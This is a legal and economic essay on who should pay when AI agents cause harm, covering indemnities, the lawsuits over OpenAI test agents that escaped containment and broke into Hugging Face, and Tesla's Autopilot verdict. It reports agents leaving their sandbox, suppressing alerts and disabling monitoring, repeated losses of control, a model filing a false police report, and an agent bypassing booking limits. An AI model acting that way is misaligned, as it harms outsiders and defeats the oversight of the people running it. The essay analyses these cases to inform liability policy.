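Reputation can partly replace liability. If an accident cost the renovation firm $20,000 in reputation, the firm would check the system at *p* = 60% even if the developer paid for all the damage. This works only if people hear about the mistake and connect it with the business. Moffatt knew which airline had given the wrong answer, but a rejected applicant rarely learns why an employer turned them down. Under developer liability, the risk to its reputation may also deter a firm from using a worthwhile system if it knows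 it won't bother to check.

A court could try to get both precautions by holding the firm liable if it hadn't checked and the developer liable if it had. In the example, the firm would then check. But the engineer's work would reduce the developer's expected damages so much that raising *p* from 60% to 70% would save the developer only $60, less than the $100 cost. If the court could verify that a check took place but not what it found, the firm might pay for one and ignore the result.

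The model describes a person who approves one recommendation at a time. An agent may take hundreds of steps, so checking its work takes more effort and catches less. De Chiara and colleagues find that when checking isn't worth the effort, holding the developer liable works at least as well as holding the human liable. This supports making developers pay for many of the harms agents cause. However, the model leaves out permission limits, which can prevent harm without anyone reading the agent's output and are easy for a court to verify. Deployers should keep some liability for failing to set them.

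### Passing the cost back to the developer

The model also leaves out contracts that shift the damages after an accident. Suppose the law makes an airline liable for its booking agent's mistakes, which cost $100,000 a year. The developer could halve that cost by testing and retraining the agent on the airline's tasks, for $30,000 a year. The airline would pay for this work, but it can't tell how carefully the developer has done it.

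An indemnity solves this problem. If the developer promises to cover the airline's liability, it expects to pay $100,000 without the extra work and $80,000 with it, including the cost of the work, so it has its own reason to do the work properly. Both companies gain if the airline pays between $80,000 and $100,000 for the indemnity. The airline would then have little reason to limit the agent's permissions, so the developer should make these limits a condition of the indemnity or leave part of each loss with the airline.

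Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over material its AI software generates. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to preventing infringement. A similar promise covering side effects would give a developer a direct reason to spend more on alignment.

Chang expects vendors and employers to divide the risk through negotiated indemnities, and notes that Workday already negotiates them with its customers. In theory, unequal bargaining power should not prevent these agreements, because a dominant developer could charge the airline $99,000 for the indemnity and keep nearly all the gain.

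For small deployers, however, negotiating may cost more than it is worth, as it would have for PocketOS. The developer will probably offer them standard terms that cap its own liability. If it has few competitors, those terms may even require a café with an ordering agent to indemnify the developer. The café would then pay for accidents that only better training of the model could prevent, and the developer would save nothing by preventing them.

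If a large deployer gets an indemnity from a start-up, the promise is worth no more than the start-up's assets and insurance. Every customer's agent runs on the same model, so one flaw can cause accidents for many of them at once. A start-up with $1 million could pay ten customers $100,000 each, but if a hundred customers claimed that amount in the same month, each would get only $10,000.

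## OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face: negligence or strict liability for the developer?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing experimental models, not a deployed product, so no customer had set the task or accepted any terms.

OpenAI had trained the models, given the agents their tools and set their task, so it was the developer, deployer and user. Hugging Face was an outsider. The break-in was a side effect, because OpenAI wanted to measure what the agents could do in a closed environment, not to enter another company's systems. Because OpenAI held all three roles, a court only has to decide whether it should pay because it was careless or simply because its agents did the harm. The court doesn't have to divide the blame among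 companies in a supply chain.

### A nonprofit's lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC described this as apparently the first public case that tries to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. LASST is not asking for damages but for an injunction that forbids OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's computers without permission, directly or through agents. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST also wants a general ban on unlawful or unfair business practices.

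The nonprofit LASST sued OpenAI although no agent had hacked it. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice that breaks another law if the practice caused the plaintiff a loss. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST claims as its loss the "dozens of hours" of other work its staff gave up to brief regulators and the public about the incident. The claim is plausible because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in 2023, in a dispute between a doctors' association and a health insurer.

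LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not suing. He put this down to "structural reasons". If the main victim doesn't sue, the developer pays no damages under either negligence or strict liability. Other people's lawsuits are a weak substitute, because an injunction might make OpenAI test more carefully but would not make it pay for the harm to Hugging Face.

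OpenAI said the incident was serious and that it had taken several actions in response, but it called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into its public models but deliberately leaves them out while experimenting, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the break-in only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

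The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is weaker evidence of foreseeability than it looks, because it doesn't show how many of these escapes OpenAI knew about before July. Any that it discovered later, while searching its records, could not have served as a warning.

California is suing OpenAI for public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers many people at once. It is also suing for unfair competition, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it ran its tests. The state wants an injunction, an order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

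The size of the fines depends on what counts as a violation. If 80 escapes each counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for the company. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for every person a company misled, and a million misled people would bring the fines to $2.5 billion. The larger sum would punish OpenAI for what it told the public about its tests. A developer could avoid such fines by testing more safely, but promising less would be cheaper. The nuisance claim gives a better incentive, because it concerns the danger itself and a judge could order OpenAI to contain its tests properly.

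OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No ruling had been reported in either lawsuit by early December.

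Both plaintiffs also address who should pay for prevention. The California Attorney General's press release *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) objects to the public having to pay for protection from OpenAI's experiments. LASST points to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority, and accuses OpenAI of leaving others to bear the harm its decisions cause.

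They are right that OpenAI can take the cheapest precaution. It can seal one test environment, whereas everyone with a computer on the internet would have to defend against whatever gets out. But companies need good security against human hackers anyway, so only part of what they spend on it is due to OpenAI's tests.

### What section 1714.46 changes

LASST relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, created by AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

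Without this provision, a developer might gain from giving its agents more freedom, because the more steps an agent chose for itself, the more easily the developer could say that the harm was not its doing. Section 1714.46 removes that advantage, but it does not make anyone liable. Defendants can still use other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. OpenAI could reply that it could not have foreseen the escape, or that Hugging Face's own security was poor.

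OpenAI can't argue in its defence that its agents acted on their own, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted what they would do. These arguments can be close, and a court that accepted the second too easily would in effect allow the first. The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which describes a hacked company better than a nonprofit that spent time responding to someone else's hack. OpenAI may therefore argue that LASST can't use the section at all.

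### Hacking laws and intent

LASST mainly alleges that OpenAI broke California's hacking law, section 502 of the Penal Code. The law applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access one. The federal hacking statute similarly requires intentional access. These requirements protect people who enter a system by mistake.

Claims that require proof of knowledge fit the Hugging Face incident badly because it is unclear whose knowledge counts. OpenAI's engineers knew they were running a hacking test, but by the company's account they did not know that agents had got into Hugging Face. The agents did the hacking, but the law doesn't recognise software as a person who can know things. Section 1714.46 doesn't solve this, because it only removes a defence, and the plaintiff must still prove knowledge.

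Lotz reports that LASST alleges both that the agents acted "knowingly" and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Someone is wilfully blind if they strongly suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it. LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were running out of control before July, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The argument could succeed if OpenAI ignored clear signs of this, but merely missing them would be carelessness, which does not violate section 502.

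A knowledge requirement also gives developers an incentive to monitor their agents less. A company that monitors its agents closely will learn of more break-ins while they are still going on, which makes it easier to prove that it knew. The rule on wilful blindness covers only a company that already suspects something, so it doesn't cover one that never paid for the monitoring that would have made it suspicious.

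The Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that, because the software has no intentions, the law should apply objective standards to the people and companies that design, deploy and use it. These standards judge conduct by what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should get a lighter duty by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

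That principle is persuasive in this case. If OpenAI had asked an employee to take a hacking test, and the employee had broken into Hugging Face to get a better score, Hugging Face could have argued that OpenAI was vicariously liable. It makes little sense for OpenAI to be safer from liability because it used several hundred agents instead.

But a court could apply an objective standard to either the agents or OpenAI. If it asks whether the agents behaved as a reasonable person would, the answer is plainly no, and OpenAI pays no matter how carefully it prepared the test, which is close to strict liability. If it asks whether OpenAI behaved reasonably, this is ordinary negligence, and Hugging Face has to show what OpenAI should have done differently. Under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, Hugging Face wouldn't have to prove intent in either case, but only the first approach gives OpenAI a reason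 to take precautions that a court can't see.

### What a court can see of OpenAI's precautions

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers, although most legal scholars of AI liability have been hostile to it. He considers it general and flexible enough for models that do many kinds of work. It also takes better account of the benefits that risky activities bring to other people and, unlike product liability, applies to internal tests.

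Negligence law is well suited to much of what California alleges. A court can find out whether the test environment had a path to the internet, who was watching the agents and how soon OpenAI noticed the escape. It can also judge the decision to run the tests without the usual safeguards. That decision has a legitimate reason, since a test with the safeguards on may not reveal what the model itself can do. But the test environment then has to be more secure, because the safeguards are no longer there to restrain the agents.

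As with the heating agent, a court would find the alignment effort much harder to judge, and even harder here because the model was still experimental.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects spending. Without precautions, a developer's tests cause an average of $10 million a year in harm to outsiders. Good containment costs $1 million and prevents 80% of the harm. Alignment training costs $600,000 and halves whatever harm remains. A cheaper form of containment, which every other developer uses, costs $200,000 and prevents half the harm.

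| Rule | Spending on precautions | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Negligence, court accepts cheap containment | $200,000 | $5 million | $5.2 million |
| Negligence, court demands good containment | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| Strict liability | $1.6 million | $1 million | $2.6 million |

Under negligence, the developer skips the training because the court can't check it. Under strict liability, it trains the model as well, as we would expect from Shavell's argument about hidden care. With these numbers, the training is worth $400,000 a year, much less than the $2.2 million society gains if the court demands good containment instead of cheap containment.

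However, the example leaves out one benefit of training. Containment protects outsiders only during the test, while training that makes a model less inclined to break into things may also benefit customers and strangers after its release. A rule that makes developers improve their containment but not their models will do little for people like the stranger on the gym's waiting list.

Because plaintiffs may be unable to prove carelessness, Ramakrishnan proposes what he calls a malfunction doctrine. When a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, the case would go to a jury even if the plaintiff has no further evidence that the developer was careless. A break-in at another company is a very clear example of such an act. Product liability already has a rule similar to the one he proposes.

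This could restore much of the missing incentive. Suppose the developer in the example has good containment, and a jury that can't assess training finds it liable in 70% of cases. The developer expects to pay $1.4 million without the training and $1.3 million with it ($700,000 in damages and $600,000 for the training), so it trains the model. If the jury found it liable in only half the cases, it would skip the training, unless the jury could at least partly tell a serious effort from a token one. The doctrine therefore works best when juries usually find developers liable, which makes it similar to strict liability.

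Hugging Face's losses were probably mostly staff time and the cost of investigating and securing its systems, so OpenAI could invoke the rule against claims for purely economic loss. This argument would fail under the wider duty of care Ramakrishnan proposes, because a person who did what the agents did would be committing a crime.

### Industry custom

In the example, the worst outcome under negligence occurs when a court accepts whatever other developers do as reasonable care. OpenAI stresses in its reply to California that every major lab faces the same problem, which could encourage a court to apply that standard.

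There is some evidence that they do. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that several of these companies were investigating thousands of incidents in which models acted without human control. In one, an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Whitmer is among the lawyers, so the complaint is not an independent source, and the incidents vary widely in seriousness. But if even a small share are comparable to the Hugging Face break-in, the customary level of care among AI developers is not high.

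A court does not have to accept industry custom as the standard of care. The best-known authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, another tugboat case, which Judge Hand decided in 1932. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. Radio forecasts would have warned the crews, but neither tug had a working receiver, and most tugs didn't carry one. Hand held the tugs' owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

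Radios, however, were cheap and already available. Good containment for a test is a similar precaution, since engineers have long known how to isolate a computer from the internet. A judge who wanted to hold alignment training to a higher standard than the industry's would have to specify that standard, and nearly everyone qualified to advise the court works or has worked for a developer. Industry custom is therefore likely to set the standard for alignment, even if judges demand better containment.

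Strict liability avoids this problem, because a developer that pays for all the harm gains nothing from other developers' carelessness. This is its strongest advantage in the example, where it saves $2.6 million a year compared with negligence under a weak custom, over six times what it saves compared with negligence under a demanding one.

### Whether courts would impose strict liability

Gabriel Weil argues in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Ramakrishnan notes that Weil might apply a stricter standard to general-purpose models than to narrow ones. Hawthorne, another lawyer, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't remove the risk that agents pose to third parties.

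Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts will impose strict liability. The usual American test gives his view some support. Under the Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

OpenAI's tests would meet the last condition, since only a handful of companies test such models. The condition about physical harm is harder to meet, because physical harm means injury to people or damage to tangible property, and entering a company's computers usually causes neither. The tests could cause physical harm if agents got into the computers of a hospital or a power grid, but they would meet the condition only if a judge decided that this risk is already highly significant.

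Strict liability requires a danger that remains despite reasonable care, which creates an awkward choice for plaintiffs. California argues that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with proper containment and oversight. The better it proves this, the weaker the case for strict liability becomes. A plaintiff who wanted strict liability would have to argue that agents escape even from well-run tests. The 80 losses of control don't show this if OpenAI's tests were badly run, as California alleges. Evidence from a careful developer whose agents escaped anyway would be much more useful.

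Calo is therefore probably right about what courts will do on their own. But legislators can adopt strict liability by statute without applying the Restatement's test, as some of the bills that followed the incident would do, so his prediction isn't an argument against strict liability as a policy.

A statute would also have to account for the benefits of testing. Developers run tests partly to find out what a model can do before they release it, so a rule that makes tests expensive could lead to fewer tests and more dangerous products. This objection is strong if developers are strictly liable only for tests. It is weaker if they are also strictly liable for harm after release, because skipping a test would save them little if they had to pay for the harm it would have prevented. They would still have a reason to consider whether a test could use fewer agents than the hundreds they had planned,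 a question courts rarely consider in negligence cases.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

A large enough disaster would leave even the richest developer unable to pay the damages. Weil calls such risks uninsurable because no insurer could cover them either. An extreme catastrophe might also leave no courts to hear a lawsuit.

Weil proposes charging for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. After such a near miss, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that could have happened. Courts now usually require something like malice before awarding punitive damages. Weil would drop this requirement because the damages are meant to correct an incentive, not to punish a bad motive.

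Suppose a developer's tests carry a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and the developer can pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million of it. Better precautions would cost $40 million a year and halve the risk. They would save society $50 million a year but save the developer only $5 million, so the developer doesn't take them.

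Suppose there is also a 10% chance each year of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit, and that the same precautions would halve that chance. To make up the missing $90 million a year, punitive damages would have to be $900 million per near miss. The precautions would then save the developer another $45 million a year. Added to the $5 million, that makes $50 million, which is more than the $40 million the precautions cost.

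The Hugging Face incident is a plausible example of a near miss. Hundreds of agents acted together against a company that had nothing to do with the test, and their developer didn't notice for days. But the incident also shows how hard the method is to use. No court could confidently say whether the chance of a disaster was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and in the example that difference would change the punitive damages from $900 million to $9 million. A court would also have to judge whether the precautions that prevent small break-ins would also prevent disasters. If they don't, the developer could avoid the damages by preventing near misses while the larger danger remained.

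There are legal obstacles too. The US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, although it lets courts consider the harm that might have happened. If Hugging Face had lost $2 million, an award of $900 million would be 450 times its loss. Somebody would also have to sue for damages, which LASST can't obtain under the Unfair Competition Law and Hugging Face hasn't sought.

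### Liability and what developers disclose

Ramakrishnan's main worry about liability is that the threat of lawsuits discourages AI developers from looking for the risks of their own models and telling others about them, even though society depends on developers to discover most of those risks. This worry applies to every rule considered here.

In California's lawsuit, the attorney general cites an October report by OpenAI that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. He also cites OpenAI's research report from a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Another developer that reads the complaint may decide to publish less. OpenAI has already become less forthcoming with the state if, as the state alleges, the company answered a subpoena mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

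Negligence and strict liability discourage different disclosures. Under negligence, a developer is most exposed by documents showing that it knew of a risk and did nothing, so it may avoid recording its concerns or doing the research that would raise them. Under strict liability, such documents matter less, because the developer owes the same compensation whether or not it knew. But it has more reason to hide the incident itself, since any victim who learns what happened can claim. Weil's punitive damages would make that reason much stronger, because a developer might expect to pay $900 million if a near miss became known.

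A developer will find it difficult to hide an incident that the victim notices first, as Hugging Face did, but much easier if its agents have entered the systems of a small organisation that keeps poor records. The law could require developers to report such incidents, with penalties for silence large enough to outweigh the damages they would avoid.

Ramakrishnan goes further and wants the government, or independent experts, to have the power to check how developers investigate and reduce risks before any harm occurs. An inspector could examine a test's containment before the test starts and require repairs, without having to show that the developer knew of the flaw, that anyone had suffered a loss or that a victim was willing to sue.

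## Tesla's Autopilot verdict: who pays when the user misuses the system

OpenAI had no customer to blame for the Hugging Face break-in. When a customer has been careless, a company can argue that the customer misused its product and should pay for the harm. Tesla argued this after a driver using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, reached for his phone and caused a fatal crash. In August 2025 a Miami jury put most of the blame on the driver but still ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

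Autopilot is much simpler than an AI agent and, unlike the systems Britain's new law covers, is not fully driverless. But its driver, like many users of agents, has to supervise a system that people tend to stop watching because it usually works well.

### The crash and the verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was steering, and its cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator, and the car reached 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

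The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) summarizes the pretrial evidence. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it did not warn McGee about them or brake. McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. He knew it was his job to stop at signs, but he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

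Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software also let them use it on country roads. The software locked out drivers who ignored repeated alerts. It had locked McGee out 23 times in three months, but he could soon turn Autopilot back on after a lockout. Tesla recorded the lockouts but did not significantly restrict his use.

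The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million and put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla, so Tesla's share was $42.57 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that $19.5 million of this was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages for them to split. McGee had already settled with them. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement.

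Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. The cap is $127.71 million if only Tesla's share of the compensation counts, but Judge Bloom used the full $129 million, which would allow $387 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August, and no news of a ruling had appeared by early December.

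The punitive damages matter a great deal for Tesla's incentives because they raise its payment from a third of the harm to almost twice the harm. Without them, the driver would owe the other $86 million, which few drivers could pay. On Shavell's reasoning, paying almost twice the harm would be about right if Tesla escaped liability for roughly half the harm its system causes. Tesla does escape some liability. Marquette University Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver with 67% of the blame would collect nothing. But juries award punitive damages for bad conduct, and nothing suggests that this jury considered how much liability Tesla escapes.

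### When misuse defeats a claim

A product has to be reasonably safe when people use it as intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee. If the misuse was unforeseeable, the product is not defective and the claim fails. The commentary on section 402A of the Restatement's second edition gives the example of someone who knocks a bottle against a radiator to get the cap off. If the bottle breaks and cuts him, the seller is not liable.

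A maker must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse, through either the design or a warning. It doesn't have to make the product foolproof. Under section 2 of the 1998 Restatement on product liability, someone who challenges the design must still identify a reasonable alternative.

McGee's inattention was easy to foresee. In 2017 the federal agency that investigates transport accidents had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers confine driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. The plaintiffs offered evidence that General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable roads. Tesla's cruise control already applied a lower speed limit away from highways, so the car could apparently distinguish highways from other roads, and restricting Autosteer in a similar way would probably have been cheap.

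A maker whose product is defective can still raise other defences, which lawyers often group with misuse:

- *Alteration.* Section 402A covers products that reach the user without substantial change, so a later modification can end the maker's liability if it caused the harm. The defence often fails if the maker could foresee the modification. It is also no guarantee against large verdicts: Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded.
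- *Superseding cause.* Sometimes another person's later act is so extraordinary that the law treats it as the only cause. This doesn't work if the danger of such an act is what made the maker careless in the first place, as section 449 of the second Restatement explains. Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause. Judge Bloom answered that an accident can have several causes and left the question to the jury.
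- *Comparative fault.* The misuse reduces what the maker owes without ending its liability. This is how McGee's carelessness saved Tesla two thirds of the compensation.

Tesla has avoided all liability at least once by blaming the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial in which a jury cleared Tesla over a fatal crash. The driver in that crash had been drinking and was a plaintiff in the case, whereas Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had not misused the system.

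The evidence that Autopilot caused McGee's carelessness was mixed. One of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that she had no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped things more often than other drivers, and that McGee might have been distracted in any car. But federal safety regulators had concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Judge Bloom thought the evidence was enough for a jury to consider. That seems right, though there is still real doubt about whether Autopilot made McGee careless in this crash.

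### Why a warning does not excuse an unsafe design

Tesla's manual contained pages of warnings, including one that drivers should never depend on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Under the second Restatement, a seller could assume that people would read and follow a warning, so a product that was safe if they did was not defective. Under the 1998 Restatement, a warning is no longer enough if the maker can reasonably design the danger out of the product, because warnings don't reach everyone and some people ignore them.

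The marginal form of the Hand formula gives the economic reason why a warning should not be a complete excuse. Suppose a foreseeable misuse causes $100 of expected harm per product. A warning costs $1 and prevents $60 of this harm, and a design change costs $10 and would prevent another $30. The maker should do both, because each costs less than the harm it prevents. If the warning were a complete excuse, the maker would skip the design change, saving $10 but leaving other people with $30 more harm.

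McGee never looked at the manual. In Florida, someone who hasn't read a warning usually can't claim that it was inadequate, which could encourage makers to put warnings where few people find them. Judge Bloom noted an exception when the maker is to blame for the warning going unread. The plaintiffs' expert had testified that the manual, which drivers opened on the car's touchscreen, was hard to access. The judge also found that the messages on the car's display were closer to instructions than warnings, because they told drivers to pay attention without saying that someone could die if they didn't.

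A maker's public statements also affect which misuse it can foresee. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. Anyone harmed by a driver who believes such statements can use them as evidence of a defect or an inadequate warning. But Judge Bloom dismissed a separate claim for negligent misrepresentation because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said. An outsider harmed by an AI agent whose maker exaggerated its abilities would face the same obstacle in Florida.

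### Vague instructions

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent sends out other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material for the report. The user can say that his request was lawful and general, and the developer can say that its product has plenty of lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang argue that an agent's autonomy can thus shield everyone involved from liability. They want courts to examine how the agent pursued its goal, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as evidence of what the people behind it did wrong.

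Under the misuse doctrine, the developer should bear most of the loss when an agent causes harm by filling the gaps in a vague instruction. Such instructions are foreseeable, and they usually aren't misuse, because companies sell agents on the promise that users needn't spell out every step. The user should pay a share if he had a specific reason to expect trouble, as Andrew Bird did after his agent told him that it had bypassed the gym's booking limits.

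### Permissions broader than the task needs

Suppose a florist wants an agent to add deliveries to her calendar. The set-up screen has one large button that gives the agent access to her calendar, email and files, and a small link to a page where she can choose what it can access. She presses the button. Later, while tidying a folder she shares with a wedding planner, the agent deletes the planner's contracts.

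This is highly foreseeable, since people in a hurry tend to accept the default. The company that designed the screen can prevent it for thousands of florists at once by requesting access only to the calendar. That company should bear most of the loss, unlike Tesla in Florida, and the model's developer should bear a share if better training would have kept the agent out of unrelated folders. A manual that advises customers to grant as little access as possible should not excuse either company, just as Tesla's manual did not excuse Tesla when the car allowed Autosteer on every road.

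However, a company should bear most of the loss, including outsiders' losses, if it had its own engineers and a clear choice, and gave the agent full access to save time. The misuse is still foreseeable, but the company knew what it was doing and could have avoided the harm with a few minutes' work.

### Use against the provider's terms

A provider's terms might require customers to review every payment the agent makes, while its advertisements show the agent paying invoices overnight. The provider can hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen customers skipping the review, and it could have built the agent to wait for approval. It should therefore bear most of any resulting loss, and a user who knew the rule should bear a smaller share.

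The user should bear more of the loss if the provider seriously tried to enforce its terms, for example by suspending customers who repeatedly broke them. Tesla had recorded 23 lockouts, and one of the plaintiffs' experts thought it should have disabled Autosteer for a week after three. The user should also bear more if the provider could not have detected the forbidden use at a reasonable cost. If a clinic uses an office agent to translate dosage instructions despite a clear warning, only the clinic knows that patients will rely on the result.

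A user who orders an agent to break into a competitor's network should pay for the harm, because he chose it. But the developer can foresee that some users will try this, so it should pay a share if it left out a cheap protection that would have stopped him.

The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, in *Raine v. OpenAI*. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued misuse, relying partly on ChatGPT's terms of use.

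Terms of use can also forbid so much that almost every customer breaks them, which a misuse defence can't justify. If an agent's terms require constant supervision, for instance, the provider knows that most customers won't comply. A court should treat such a clause as a sign that the provider foresaw the danger.

### Deliberate removal of safeguards

Many agents let users turn off approval requests in the settings. A user who does so has not altered the product, because the provider built the switch and expects people to use it. The user should bear a substantial share of the loss if the switch came with a clear explanation. The provider should bear the rest if the agent asked for approval so often that turning the requests off was the only practical way to use it.

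Someone who deliberately defeats a protection that the provider meant to be permanent should bear the loss, because he knew about the danger and took trouble to create it. The AI LEAD Act, an American bill, would treat deployers that intentionally misuse a system similarly. Developers can foresee that some people will try to defeat protections, but a developer should share the loss only if it neglected a reasonable protection or kept serving a customer after seeing what he had done.

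The hardest case is a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. The developer can't suspend a user or repair a copy, so it can take precautions only before release. The user should again pay first, but he may be anonymous or have no money. Hay and Spier's residual rule would then make the developer pay, which would give it a reason to build safeguards that are hard to remove. The rule could also stop developers from releasing models that are useful to many honest people. Residual liability is easiest to defend for models that could do severe harm once someone removes their safeguards.

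### The case for a broad misuse defence

The best defence of Tesla's position is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined. It calls the verdict an "innovation tax". If the car had had no driver assistance, nobody would have sued Tesla for leaving out road restrictions and driver cameras, so a company may decide that it is safest to offer no new features. Extra safety features can also do harm. A car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake when there is no danger, and the car behind may hit it.

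The Chamber also worries about hindsight. Under Florida law, juries must judge a 2019 car by the technology of 2019, but a feature that has since become common may look like it was always an obvious choice. This concern applies even more to AI agents, because a trial may come several years after the accident, when the agent is long out of date. In a similar Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in 2025, partly because Tesla's system matched the state of the art and came with repeated warnings.

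These are serious arguments, and they are strongest for features whose purpose is safety. A company that adds automatic emergency braking should not be worse off because the brakes can't prevent every crash. Autopilot fits this description less well, since Tesla's own manual said that its cruise control was for comfort and convenience, not for avoiding collisions. Most agents are also convenience products, sold to save time. If they make their users less careful, their makers should take that side effect into account.

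A broad defence works best when users can pay for the harm and can judge how safe a product is. A bank that chooses an agent for its staff may be able to do both, so Hay and Spier's argument for holding only the user liable could apply to it.

### Who pays for careless users under a narrow defence

The case for a narrow defence is that the maker can prevent foreseeable carelessness and spread the remaining losses over all its customers. Roger Traynor, a California judge, made this argument in 1944 in a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. An injury can ruin the victim, but the maker can insure against it and cover the premium by adding a little to the price of every bottle.

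The objection is that careful customers then pay for careless ones. Suppose 10% of an agent's customers let it make payments without review, and each of them causes $200 of expected harm to outsiders a year. The other 90% are careful and cause $10 each, so the average harm is $29 per customer. For $8 per customer, the developer can add a check on unusual payments that reduces the harm from each careless customer to $50. The average harm falls to $14. Adding the $8 for the check brings the total to $22, which is less than $29, so the check is worth adding.

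Assume that the developer is strictly liable except where it can plead misuse:

| Rule | Does the developer add the check? | Total cost per customer | Amount added to everyone's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad misuse defence | No | $29 | $9 |
| No misuse defence | Yes | $22 | $22 |
| Developer pays victims, but can reclaim the extra harm from careless users if it added the check | Yes | $22 | $18 |

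Under the broad defence, the developer forbids unreviewed payments in its terms and owes nothing when customers make them. The check would cost the developer $8 and save it nothing. Careless customers are liable instead, but many can't pay or haven't thought about being liable.

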